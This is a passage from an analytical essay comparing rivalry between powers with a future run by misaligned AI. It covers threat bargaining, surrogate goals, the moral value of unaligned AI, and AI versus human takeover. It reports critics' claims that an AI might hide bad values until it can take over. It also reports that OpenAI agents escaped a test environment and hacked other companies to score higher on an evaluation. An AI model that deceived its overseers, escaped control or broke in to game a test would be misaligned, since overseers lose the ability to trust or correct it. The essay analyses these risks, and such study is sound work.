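| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | No |
| The target refuses and the threatener goes ahead | −2 | −100 | Yes |

Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it would rather back down. A target that foresees this will refuse. To make the threat work, the threatener has to bind itself in advance, perhaps by handing the decision to an AI system that will automatically carry out the threat after a refusal. A target that knows about the system has to choose between losing 10 and losing 100, so it gives in, and the threatener gains 10 without tormenting anyone.

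A threat that works is extortion, but it causes no torment. Torment follows when a threatener has bound itself and the target refuses anyway, perhaps because it doubts that the threatener is serious or has a policy of never paying. If the target gives in with probability $p$, the expected value of a binding threat to the threatener is

$$10p - 2(1-p) = 12p - 2$$

which is positive when $p$ is more than 1/6. More generally, if a successful threat gains $G$ and carrying out a failed one costs $c$, a threat is worth making when

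$$p > \frac{c}{G+c}$$

So a threat can be worth making even if it will probably fail. If the target gives in 20% of the time, the threatener gains 0.4 on average, even though four out of five threats end in torment. If tormenting digital people lowers the threatener's payoff by only 0.1, a threat is worth making as long as the target gives in more than about 1% of the time.

The most torment occurs when targets give in just often enough to make threats worthwhile and refuse the rest of the time. A target is safe from threateners who know it never gives in and don't enjoy torment. If a target always gives in, it may receive many threats, but nobody has to carry them out.

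Suppose the threatener is sadistic, so that carrying out the threat gives it a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 2. It no longer has to bind itself, because it would carry out the threat after a refusal anyway. But its promise to hold back in return for payment is hard to believe, since it would still gain by tormenting people after being paid. The target may then see no point in paying.

Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be more willing than others to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargains. They cite a study in which antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminal offenders as in a comparison group. Of the offenders, 45% had convictions for robbery or extortion. Another study links Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy to threatening punishment at work. We can learn little from either study about bargaining between civilisations.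 But Althaus and Baumann add that AI systems might inherit a willingness to make threats from the people in charge of them, and such systems could do much of the bargaining in a future contest.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosts their report on its website, also studies conflict between AI systems. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the centre draws on theories of why rational states go to war even though fighting harms both sides. Each side may gain by misrepresenting what it alone knows, and both may be unable to make binding promises. AI systems that could inspect one another's code might overcome both problems, but the same ability would also make it easier for them to commit to threats.

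The simplest defence is to refuse to give in. If the target visibly commits to refusing before the threatener has committed to anything, the threatener can expect to gain nothing from a threat and has no reason to make one. But if each side commits before it learns what the other has done, the result is the −100 outcome that both wanted to avoid, and both may hurry in the hope of committing first. The target also has to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. A rival that will stop trading unless it gets a better price isn't threatening to torment anyone, and a group that treats every demand as blackmail will miss agreements that would benefit both sides.

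Tobias Baumann has developed another remedy, the surrogate goal. The target of a threat designs its bargaining AI system to care as much about preventing something harmless, such as the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact diameter, as it does about preventing torment. The rival can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If making it takes no more resources than torment would, and the system gives in just as often, the rival does at least as well as it did by threatening torment. If the threat fails, the rival makes a platinum sphere instead of causing torment.

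For this to work, the AI must remain willing to hand over star systems to prevent a sphere. Its owners don't much mind spheres, so they will be tempted to tell it to refuse. A rival that expects this will go back to threatening torment. The rival also needs some way to check what the AI cares about. Even if the scheme works, the owners still lose star systems whenever the AI gives in.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have generalised the idea. They consider people who hand their decisions to representatives, which could be AI systems. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives would have played the original game. In the example, both sides could tell their representatives to bargain over the sphere exactly as they would have over torment. The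 two sides can do this without agreeing on who should give in, but they have to trust that the representatives will treat the new game like the old one, which is hard to guarantee for AI systems that nobody fully understands.

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements don't help much against someone who wants the suffering itself. A sadist or a vengeful fanatic who accepted the sphere would give up what they valued, so the change would not leave everyone at least as well off. These methods are best suited to threateners who use suffering only as leverage and would be just as happy with a harmless threat.

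Threats are the only one of these mechanisms in which suffering itself gives a competitor an advantage. A threat of torment works better the more its target hates torment, so a compassionate civilisation could be an especially attractive target. But the threatener gains from being ready to cause suffering, and would usually prefer not to cause it. Threats therefore support Karnofsky's exception only if they often fail, or if a few failures would be terrible enough.

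### Does rivalry hold cruelty back?

Shulman's argument suggests that competition would not weed out cruel groups, even though torment uses up resources they could put into expansion or defence. An instruction to build a hell after the race takes up no more room in a probe than an instruction to build a happy society. If the Eudaimonians can keep up with the Locusts by waiting, so can sadists and fanatics. Hell would also not need a large share of a group's resources. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a ruler who set aside one in a million for torment would have 100,000 stars for it.

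Trade is a better reason for hope. In the table above, the two sides are worse off by 102 in total when a threat is carried out than when no threat is made. Both would therefore gain from a reliable agreement not to make threats, even if the threatener had to be paid a little to sign. But such agreements are most needed with fanatics, who are also the hardest people to reach them with. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics often refuse to compromise on values they hold sacred and are irrationally confident of winning. They may even welcome a war that others would see as a last resort.

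A further reason for hope is that the contest might not last. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a struggle between powerful AI systems in which the leader tries to disable a rival before the rival can protect itself. Let $A$ be the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, $D$ the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and $L$ the rival's lag behind the leader. The leader wins outright when

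$$A < L + D$$

An outright win is almost certain if the lag averages 60 units of time, preparing the attack averages 6 and preparing the defence averages 3, with little variation. If the averages are instead 15, 30 and 3, the probability of an outright win is about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think attacks are fairly likely to be faster to prepare than defences, which would favour a single winner.

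If one power won outright, it would have no rivals to outgrow or threaten, but nobody could stop it if it were cruel. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world of many powers for a similar reason. If each AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner means a 90% chance that humanity has no powerful ally. If there are many systems, about a tenth should be on humanity's side. They accept that lasting conflict could undo this advantage by making humans bystanders in a war between AI systems.

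The same reasoning has an unpleasant counterpart when it comes to cruelty. Suppose every power that could end up with a share of the galaxy has an independent 3% chance of being cruel. If one power takes everything, there is a 97% chance that nobody cruel rules anywhere and a 3% chance that the whole galaxy belongs to someone cruel. If 100 powers divide the galaxy equally, the chance that at least one of them is cruel is

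$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

Cruel rulers control 3% of the galaxy on average, whether or not it is divided. Dividing it makes them very unlikely to control most of the galaxy but very likely to control some of it, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics could keep such a share forever.

How bad that would be depends on how bad torment is compared with how good ordinary life is. In the earlier example, the galaxy was worth 10 under ordinary rulers, 0 under misaligned AI and −1,000 under cruel rulers. If its value is the sum of the values of its parts, a galaxy in which cruel rulers hold 3% and ordinary rulers hold the rest is worth about −20. Lasting rivalry would then usually be worse than a misaligned AI future with nobody in it to suffer, even though 97% of the galaxy was doing well. If a wholly cruel galaxy were worth only −10, the divided one would be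 worth 9.4.

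## What a future run by misaligned AI could be worth

Most of the examples so far have given a future run by misaligned AI a value of 0, assuming the machines would fill the galaxy with things that matter to nobody. The real value could be higher or much lower. If the AI systems have good lives, or leave a little room for humans, their future might be worth more than an ordinary case of adversarial competition. It might be worse than extinction if they use suffering minds as tools.

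### Why it could be worth almost nothing

The usual example of a misaligned AI is one that makes as many paperclips as possible, where paperclips stand for any odd goal that training might produce by accident. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, points out that human values occupy an extremely narrow part of the range of possible values. An AI with a goal from elsewhere in that range would have no reason to build anything humans would recognise as good.

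Some people find this too gloomy because they think of AI systems as humanity's children, who may do strange things with the stars but surely worthwhile ones. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. In a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Christiano imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and pursues some strange descendant of profit. That might have moral value, but it isn't obvious that it would.

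Christiano also warns against confusing an AI whose welfare matters with an AI that wants good things to happen. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still turn the galaxy into something worthless. He worries that people who rightly care about AI welfare will start approving of whatever the AI does, especially once companies can build systems that are very good at attracting sympathy.

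A galaxy with nothing good or bad in it could still be worse than human extinction. If humans died out and left the stars alone, another civilisation might eventually reach them and use them well. An AI that got there first and used them for a pointless goal would take that chance away.

### How it could be good

Barnett thinks the paperclip picture overlooks what the AI minds might be worth. According to total utilitarianism, the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, whether or not the beings who enjoy it share human preferences. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers could take satisfaction in every new paperclip, much as a person might in a luxury watch.

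This requires the machines to be conscious, which Barnett considers likely. Many people believe humans and octopuses are both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it is probably not a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a sophisticated AI could process information in the same way.

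Barnett doesn't expect the goals of a misaligned AI to be random either. Developers train AI systems on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. A misaligned system would probably still think in those terms and might care about some of the same things people do. But Barnett accepts that an AI can learn a human concept without sharing the preference behind it.

Humans might do less good with the galaxy than one would hope, since few are total utilitarians. When people create large numbers of conscious creatures, they mostly do it for some other purpose, such as producing food. Barnett expects that people who had solved alignment would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AI systems would then depend on whether such systems were the cheapest way to produce what people wanted to buy, and a misaligned AI civilisation would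 face much the same costs. Barnett concludes that alignment could be either good or bad from a total utilitarian point of view. The case for alignment is much clearer for people alive today, because they want to stay alive.

The main objection is that people who set out to create value could produce far more of it than an economy does as a side effect. A critic in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects most future beings to exist for reasons other than economic production. Suppose a computer built to run good lives contains 1,000 times as much wellbeing as one that does industrial work. If humans devoted only 1% of their computers to good lives and the rest to industry, they would create about 11 times as much wellbeing as if they used them all for industry. Some humans already want to create happy beings, but nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would. Still,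 the critic grants that these points don't make a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be worth less.

The objection is weaker when the alternative is adversarial competition. The critic expects more altruism from people who reflect at length, but rivals hurrying to settle the galaxy may never do so. Shulman's patient Eudaimonians, who race first and build happy societies afterwards, would keep the advantage unless they lost sight of that goal during the race.

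Despite the PepsiCo comparison, Christiano thinks some unaligned AI systems would be good successors to humanity. He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so handing control to a good successor has to be worth more than 90.

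Christiano's example is a simulated civilisation that evolved much as humanity did. If many civilisations across the universe each handed their world to a simulated one instead of risking extinction, they would in effect swap homes, and none would die out. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping the old one, so each host would first test whether its guests would make the same sacrifice. Christiano calls this idea "completely insane" and has no plan to carry it out. He uses it to argue that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be acceptable, and that researchers should find out which others are. An AI that came out of ordinary training would have a very different history from an evolved civilisation, so the example is weak evidence about how good that AI would be.

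Christiano's best guess was that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would make up for 25% of the expected value lost by building it, though he thought further study could move this to 0% or above 90%. Even at 25%, a future run by misaligned AI could rank above one of ordinary adversarial competition. If an aligned future is worth 100 and competition is worth 10, misaligned AI would be worth 25, more than competition even if no cruel victors emerged from it. Christiano would still much rather build aligned AI, because it leaves people free to think longer before they do anything irreversible.

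A misaligned AI might also leave humans a small but good world of their own. If it expanded as fast as possible, its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, keeping people alive through this would very likely delay the expansion by less than a year and probably use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might accept that loss. But such slight concern would do little to prevent deaths from other causes, and an AI fighting a war for control would have a much stronger reason to kill people.

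If value grows in proportion to resources, one surviving solar system adds almost nothing. But if a moral view caps value so low that one happy society reaches half the maximum, an AI that spared that society and did nothing terrible elsewhere would preserve half of the value any future could have. The outcome also depends on how the AI cares about humans, since one that merely wanted the species to continue could store people unconscious in containers or keep them alive in misery.

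### How it could be worse than extinction

Misaligned AI could cause great suffering without being cruel. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, observe that many kinds of animals have something like pain, which helps guide their behaviour. Since evolution produced pain, it may be the simplest way to do this. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might build worker robots and software that feel pain for the same reason. Humans evolved empathy because they had to live with one another, but an AI with no equals might have no use for it. It could therefore tolerate far more suffering than a human civilisation, where somebody would object.

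The argument depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI could run astronomical numbers of them without noticing or caring. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, few of the AI's programs may be capable of it. A superintelligence could also design minds from scratch and might guide their behavior in ways that never evolved in animals, so pain in animals is only weak evidence about pain in machines.

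AI systems that obey their makers could be just as indifferent. Sotala and Gloor mention an AI that cares only about humans, perhaps because its makers did, and ignores suffering in every other kind of mind. Jon Leighton and David Veldran warn in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) that AI aligned with society's current values could lock in society's moral blind spots. Tools that suffer therefore lower the value of misaligned AI relative to competition only if the competitors would take more care, which people in a race might not do.

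Tomasik worries more about AI whose goals come close to human values but miss. His simplest example is an AI that has a perfect description $V$ of everything humans value and is told to maximise it. If a software error changes a plus sign to a minus, the AI maximises $-V$ and builds the worst future it can. The more accurate the description, the worse the result. Tomasik compares this to a typo during the 2016 US presidential campaign. A member of Hillary Clinton's staff, asked about a suspicious email, replied that it was "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

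Engineers could guard against a flipped sign with error-correcting memory or independent checks, and Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic. In a milder version, humans ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is and fills the galaxy with people who have severe depression or schizophrenia. Because the AI isn't trying to make anyone suffer, each of these minds would suffer far less than the victims of a flipped sign, but there could be enormously many of them.

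A sign error is most worrying when the goal is to minimise something that is already rare, such as suffering. Suppose the future would normally contain one millionth of the suffering that it could contain. Teaching an AI to minimise suffering could prevent that millionth at best, while an AI that maximised suffering by mistake would raise it to the maximum. If the chance of the mistake is $p$, expected suffering increases when

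$$p > 10^{-6}$$

By contrast, someone who wants more happiness has little to fear from an AI that minimises happiness, because most futures contain only a tiny fraction of the happiness they could contain. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and does not conclude that caring about suffering is harmful.

Near misses complicate the case for alignment research. Without it, an AI's goals would have nothing to do with human values, so a near miss would be very unlikely. Perfect research would also remove the risk. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower it. Tomasik suggests working directly on ways to avoid near misses, which seems more promising than trying to adjust the total amount of alignment research.

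He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than complete misses. An AI that understood happiness badly might still know to avoid torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate people in agony if the results were useful. In some near misses, the AI's concept of a conscious mind would be so distorted that it would create hardly any minds. A commenter on Davidson's argument points out that people who work on alignment mostly affect the cases in which it barely succeeds or barely fails, and that an AI whose alignment barely fails is more likely than most to keep some human values. That makes both a fairly good AI future and a terrible near miss more likely.

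Conflict between misaligned AI systems could add to the suffering. Two paperclip maximisers would threaten each other's paperclips, since neither cares about suffering, but a rival could blackmail an AI with partly human values by threatening to cause suffering. Partial success in alignment could therefore make a future run by that AI worse if there is conflict, even though it makes that future better otherwise.

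### Above or below competition

To see how these possibilities combine, return to the scale on which competition is worth 10 without cruel victors and −1,000 with them. Suppose misaligned AI has a 25% chance of producing thriving minds worth 20 and is otherwise worth 0. Its average is then 5, and it beats competition as soon as the chance of cruel victors exceeds

$$\frac{10 - 5}{10 + 1000} \approx 0.5\%$$

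Suppose that misaligned AI also has a 1% chance of a near miss worth −1,000, taken from the cases that were worth 0. Its average falls below zero, to −5, because the 1% chance of a near miss outweighs the 25% chance of a thriving machine civilisation. The threshold rises to about 1.5%.

A future run by misaligned AI ranks below one of competition if the AI minds are unconscious, if most value comes from people who deliberately create it and some of the competitors would do so, or if near misses are more likely than cruel victors. It ranks above competition if conscious AI minds would probably have good lives, or if the competitors would neglect everything except growth. For someone who gives great weight to suffering, even an empty galaxy may rank above competition.

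### When an AI or a person seizes control

Adversarial competition could end with one person in charge of everything. An AI in that position might be better or worse. Writing for Forethought, Tom Davidson compares how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. People still benefit from bad behaviour during their lives, since nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. AI developers can choose what to reward, and they can monitor what a system does and even much of what it thinks. Davidson described the AI systems of early 2025 as humble, cooperative and kind, and thinks future ones will, on average, live up to human moral standards better than people do.

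An average person is unlikely to seize control of the world, and so is an average AI. A comparison between humans and AIs should therefore include only those who would, and they are probably worse than the rest. This selection matters more for AI because people know much less about what its values will be. Most humans care about friendship, love and games, while an AI might care about almost anything.

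Davidson draws this as two bell curves, and some made-up numbers show how it works. Let the goodness of AI values have a mean of 1 and a spread (standard deviation) of 2, and let human values have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Suppose that only those who score below −1 seize power. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the average score of those below a cut-off $c$ is

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

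Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve that lies below $z$. With these numbers $z$ is −1 for both groups, so about 16% of each would seize power, and $\varphi(z)/\Phi(z)$ is about 1.525. The average among AI systems that seize power is $1 - 2 \times 1.525$, or about −2.05. Among humans who seize power it is about −1.53. So the AI systems that seize power are worse on average than the humans who do, even though AI systems as a whole are better on average than humans.

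This result depends heavily on the spreads. Davidson suspects that the bad end of the human range extends far. If human values also have a spread of 2, the humans who seize power average about −2.28 and are again worse than the AI systems.

Davidson's more important reply is that the cut-off is in the wrong place. Whether someone is willing to seize power depends mainly on how much they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and less on what they want the future to contain. An AI with admirable goals might take over because it was sure that nobody else would achieve them as well. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good goals.

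We can add this to the model by treating respect for rules and goodness of values as two traits with correlation $\rho$. If the 16% of each group with the least respect for rules seize power, the average goodness of their values is $\mu - 1.525\rho\sigma$.

| Correlation between respect for rules and good values | AI systems that seize power | Humans who seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.05 | −1.53 |
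| 0.66 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the correlation is below about 0.66, the AI systems have the higher average. The correlation could also differ between humans and AI systems. People who seize power for themselves tend to be callous and self-obsessed, so among humans a willingness to break rules may be a strong sign of bad values. If the correlation is 1 for humans and 0.5 for AI, the average is −1.53 for humans and −0.53 for AI.

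Sadism and revenge also count against human rulers. An AI with alien goals would have no wish to torment anyone, and its developers will presumably try not to reward such wishes in training. A few sadists barely change the average in the bell curves, but they can change it enormously on the scale used earlier. If 2% of the people who might seize power would build a future worth −1,000, they would lower the average by 20 points, twice the value of the future an ordinary ruler would build. Davidson acknowledges that much cruelty is a means to an end, so a ruler who already has everything may have less reason to mistreat people.

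Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler would, for instance when rivals make threats. But the human could avoid the same mistakes by taking an AI's advice.

Davidson's biggest reservation concerns how developers will train future systems. As internet text runs out, more of the training will consist of automated tasks, such as writing software, in which a program rewards success. That could produce drives to make progress every minute and to avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI with such drives might use much of the universe for something of little value to humans. He still expects it to have picked up other drives from training in honesty and helpfulness, and to create a lot of value. He suggests developers could train a coding system in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers it has to treat well.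 On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

### What the critics dispute

Forethought's argument also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where much of the criticism concerns what a takeover would imply about how hard alignment is. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Hubinger expects developers to rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which makes alignment harder. If alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to take over and more likely to have bad values when it does. Takeover and bad values would then be closely linked, as in the top row of the table.

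Other critics doubt that good behaviour in training reveals much about an AI's goals. A capable AI with any long-term goal, including making paperclips, has a reason to behave perfectly until it can take over, because its developers might change it if it misbehaved. Training rewards good behaviour whatever goal produces it. Even without deception, a system may learn the wrong lesson. In one well-known case, researchers tried to teach a system to identify tumours, but it learned to identify rulers. The goals of more complex systems could be much harder to put into words, contrary to Davidson's expectation that an AI would care about things humans can recognise.

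One commenter describes Claude, Anthropic's AI system, as a fictional character played by an underlying model that could equally well play a villain. Another replies that a system that plays a kind character in every situation that matters is kind. Their disagreement is about whether having just taken over the world would be so unlike anything in training that the model would stop playing the character.

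Critics also argue that human rulers seem less likely than AI to cause extinction, because people need other people. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs living subjects. Human rulers can also die or change their minds, and a later generation might recover. Others reply that a tyrant with advanced AI could become immortal and might replace human companions with AI ones that were funnier or more obedient. A ruler who wanted to survive as long as physics allowed might also use distant galaxies as fuel and leave nothing for anyone else.

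After reading Davidson's arguments, one commenter who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk thought human takeover would probably be better than AI takeover, though with significant uncertainty.

### What good behaviour can show

Davidson's claim that the AI systems of early 2025 behaved well has some support. One LessWrong commenter, citing experiments in which language models play simple games about sharing and cooperation, guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic and cooperative than a typical Western person, and that most other models were about the same or a bit worse. But the models couldn't earn or lose money in the games and would have had no use for it, so they may have looked more generous than they would have if, like human players, they had something at stake.

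Another commenter points out that users can easily bypass a model's niceness with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around its training. A model that shares fairly in a game may care about fairness, or it may only have learned that its developers reward fair sharing.

Tests are better at revealing bad values than at confirming good ones. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have good values or to be hiding bad ones. It passes a test 99% of the time if its values are good and 95% of the time if it is hiding bad ones, since it knows how it ought to behave. A pass raises the probability of good values only from 50% to

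$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.95} \approx 51\%$$

while a failure lowers it to about 17%. More tests of the same sort won't help much if a system that can hide its values in one can hide them in all.

Historians have long recorded what people do with power, although no ruler has ever had power that nobody could resist. No AI system has ever ruled anything. Researchers could try to convince a model that it had taken over the world and watch what it did, but a model clever enough to take over might suspect a test.

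## What exceptions to the order mean for the case for caution

Nobody knows whether adversarial competition would be worse on average than a future run by misaligned AI, and reasonable assumptions support either answer. Many policies are right or wrong whichever is worse. Karnofsky's case for caution depends mainly on both futures being much worse than the alternatives, so it can hold even if the order between them has exceptions. The order matters when a policy makes one of the two less likely and the other more likely.

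### What the two frames recommend

In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky suggests that people who take the caution frame could build trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, an international conference that aims to reduce the risk of military conflict. They could also discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, and press AI companies to think harder before they publish or scale up their work. Slower progress would leave more time for alignment research and negotiation, and the world could put off irreversible steps, such as a scramble for the galaxy.

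People who take the competition frame point out that whoever leads could decide how to regulate a flood of new technology and whether to entrench one group's power. They might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or help companies with wise leaders move faster. They also tend to favour a more adversarial foreign policy.

Karnofsky fears that people will give competition too much weight for poor reasons. They tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured company is more exciting than asking everyone to wait, and it can make money. Falling behind a frightening rival is easier to imagine than a galaxy that goes badly because everyone rushed. Talk of misaligned AI makes many people think of *The Terminator*. Someone caught up in the race may play down the risk and rush unsafe systems into use.

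These are reasons to discount the popularity of the competition frame, but they don't show that it is wrong. The frames also don't always lead to their usual policies. For example, someone who takes the caution frame might want one country to hurry now so that it gains a long enough lead to slow down later.

The case for caution depends largely on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would make the future drastically less good ranged from less than 5% to more than 95%.

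### When the order of the two worst futures matters

Let $G$, $M$ and $A$ be the average values of a good future, a misaligned AI future and adversarial competition. Suppose a policy makes misaligned AI less likely by $x$ percentage points and adversarial competition less likely by $y$ points, and makes the good future more likely by the same total. The expected value rises in proportion to

$$x(G - M) + y(G - A)$$

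Both terms are positive as long as the good future is better than the other two, so the policy is right whichever of those two futures is worse.

Now suppose the policy cuts the chance of misaligned AI by $x$ points but *raises* the chance of adversarial competition by $y$. It is right only if

$$x(G - M) > y(G - A)$$

With $x = y = 5$, $G = 100$ and $M = 0$, the left side is 500. The policy passes if competition is worth 10 ($A = 10$), because the right side is then 450, but fails if competition is worth −10, which raises the right side to 550. When $x$ and $y$ are equal, the result depends only on whether $A$ is greater than $M$.

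Few real policies would make such an even trade. To break even, a policy has to remove $(G-A)/(G-M)$ points of misaligned AI risk for each point of competition it adds. In the table, $G$ is still 100 and $M$ is still 0, and competition is worth 10 under ordinary victors and −1,000 under cruel ones, as in the earlier example.

| Chance that the victors are cruel | Average value of competition | Points of misaligned AI risk to remove per point of competition added |
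|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 1.00 |
| 3% | −20.3 | 1.20 |
| 10% | −91 | 1.91 |
| 50% | −495 | 5.95 |

The order of the two futures reverses at about 1%, but the required trade hardly changes there. A policy that removes two points of misaligned AI risk for each point of competition it adds meets the requirement in every row except the last. The size of the gap between the two futures therefore usually matters more than their order.

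This is because the good future is worth far more than both. If it were worth only 20, the policy would have to remove 0.5 points in the first row and about 2 in the third. People who expect a negotiated settlement or a long reflection to turn out mediocre therefore have more reason to care about the order of the bottom two futures.

The size of the risk also limits $x$. Someone who puts the chance of misaligned AI at 2% cannot believe that a policy will cut it by 5 percentage points, so they will find few such trades worth making. At 90%, they may accept a lot of extra rivalry in return for a slower pace.

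The inequality is reversed for someone who wants to speed up a trusted developer. They accept more risk of misaligned AI in the hope of avoiding a struggle between rivals, or of putting better people in charge if a struggle happens. In the fourth row, each point of competition risk they avoid justifies up to 1.91 points of extra misaligned AI risk.

### The July letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

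A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Willison (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signers wanted mechanisms ready for later use and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

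Of the year's proposals, this one seems most likely to lower both dangers. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. A reliable way to check whether rivals have slowed down, and to respond if they haven't, could change those incentives. Developers could then spend more time on safety, and governments would have less reason to fear a surprise.

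But the effect of these tools depends on who uses them. A government could use them to hold back its rivals while continuing its own projects, which might increase the danger of adversarial competition.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's runaway agents had shown what misaligned systems might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment in AI models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought current models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

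The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei (2026) outlined possible US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also include measures to pace development in general and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Under this limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

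Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said this had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

The plan mixes the two frames. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. The evaluators fit the caution frame well, since they could catch unsafe practices and make it easier for rivals to trust one another's promises. Waiting periods are more of a trade-off, because they should lower the risk of misaligned AI at the companies that observe them but could let a rival that doesn't wait catch up. Several powers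 might then reach advanced AI around the same time.

Export controls are supposed to prevent that by preserving a lead that lets careful companies slow down. If the controls work, no rival will be close enough to start a scramble. But China's leaders might instead conclude that they have been shut out and must hurry. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the controls raise or lower the chance of adversarial competition.

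The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the plan barely slows anything. If AI could escape control after six more generations of models, waiting 14 days each time would buy

$$6 \times 14 = 84 \text{ days}$$

On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei hopes for. But Anthropic has not adopted the longer waits on its own. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

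Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good safety practices because these attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. But he accepts Amodei's view that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

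Others distrust the AI companies that argue for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. Some critics go further and call the campaign a plot to win rules that favour big companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to gain share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but a company that sincerely holds it could still write rules that protect its lead.

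### OpenAI's limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

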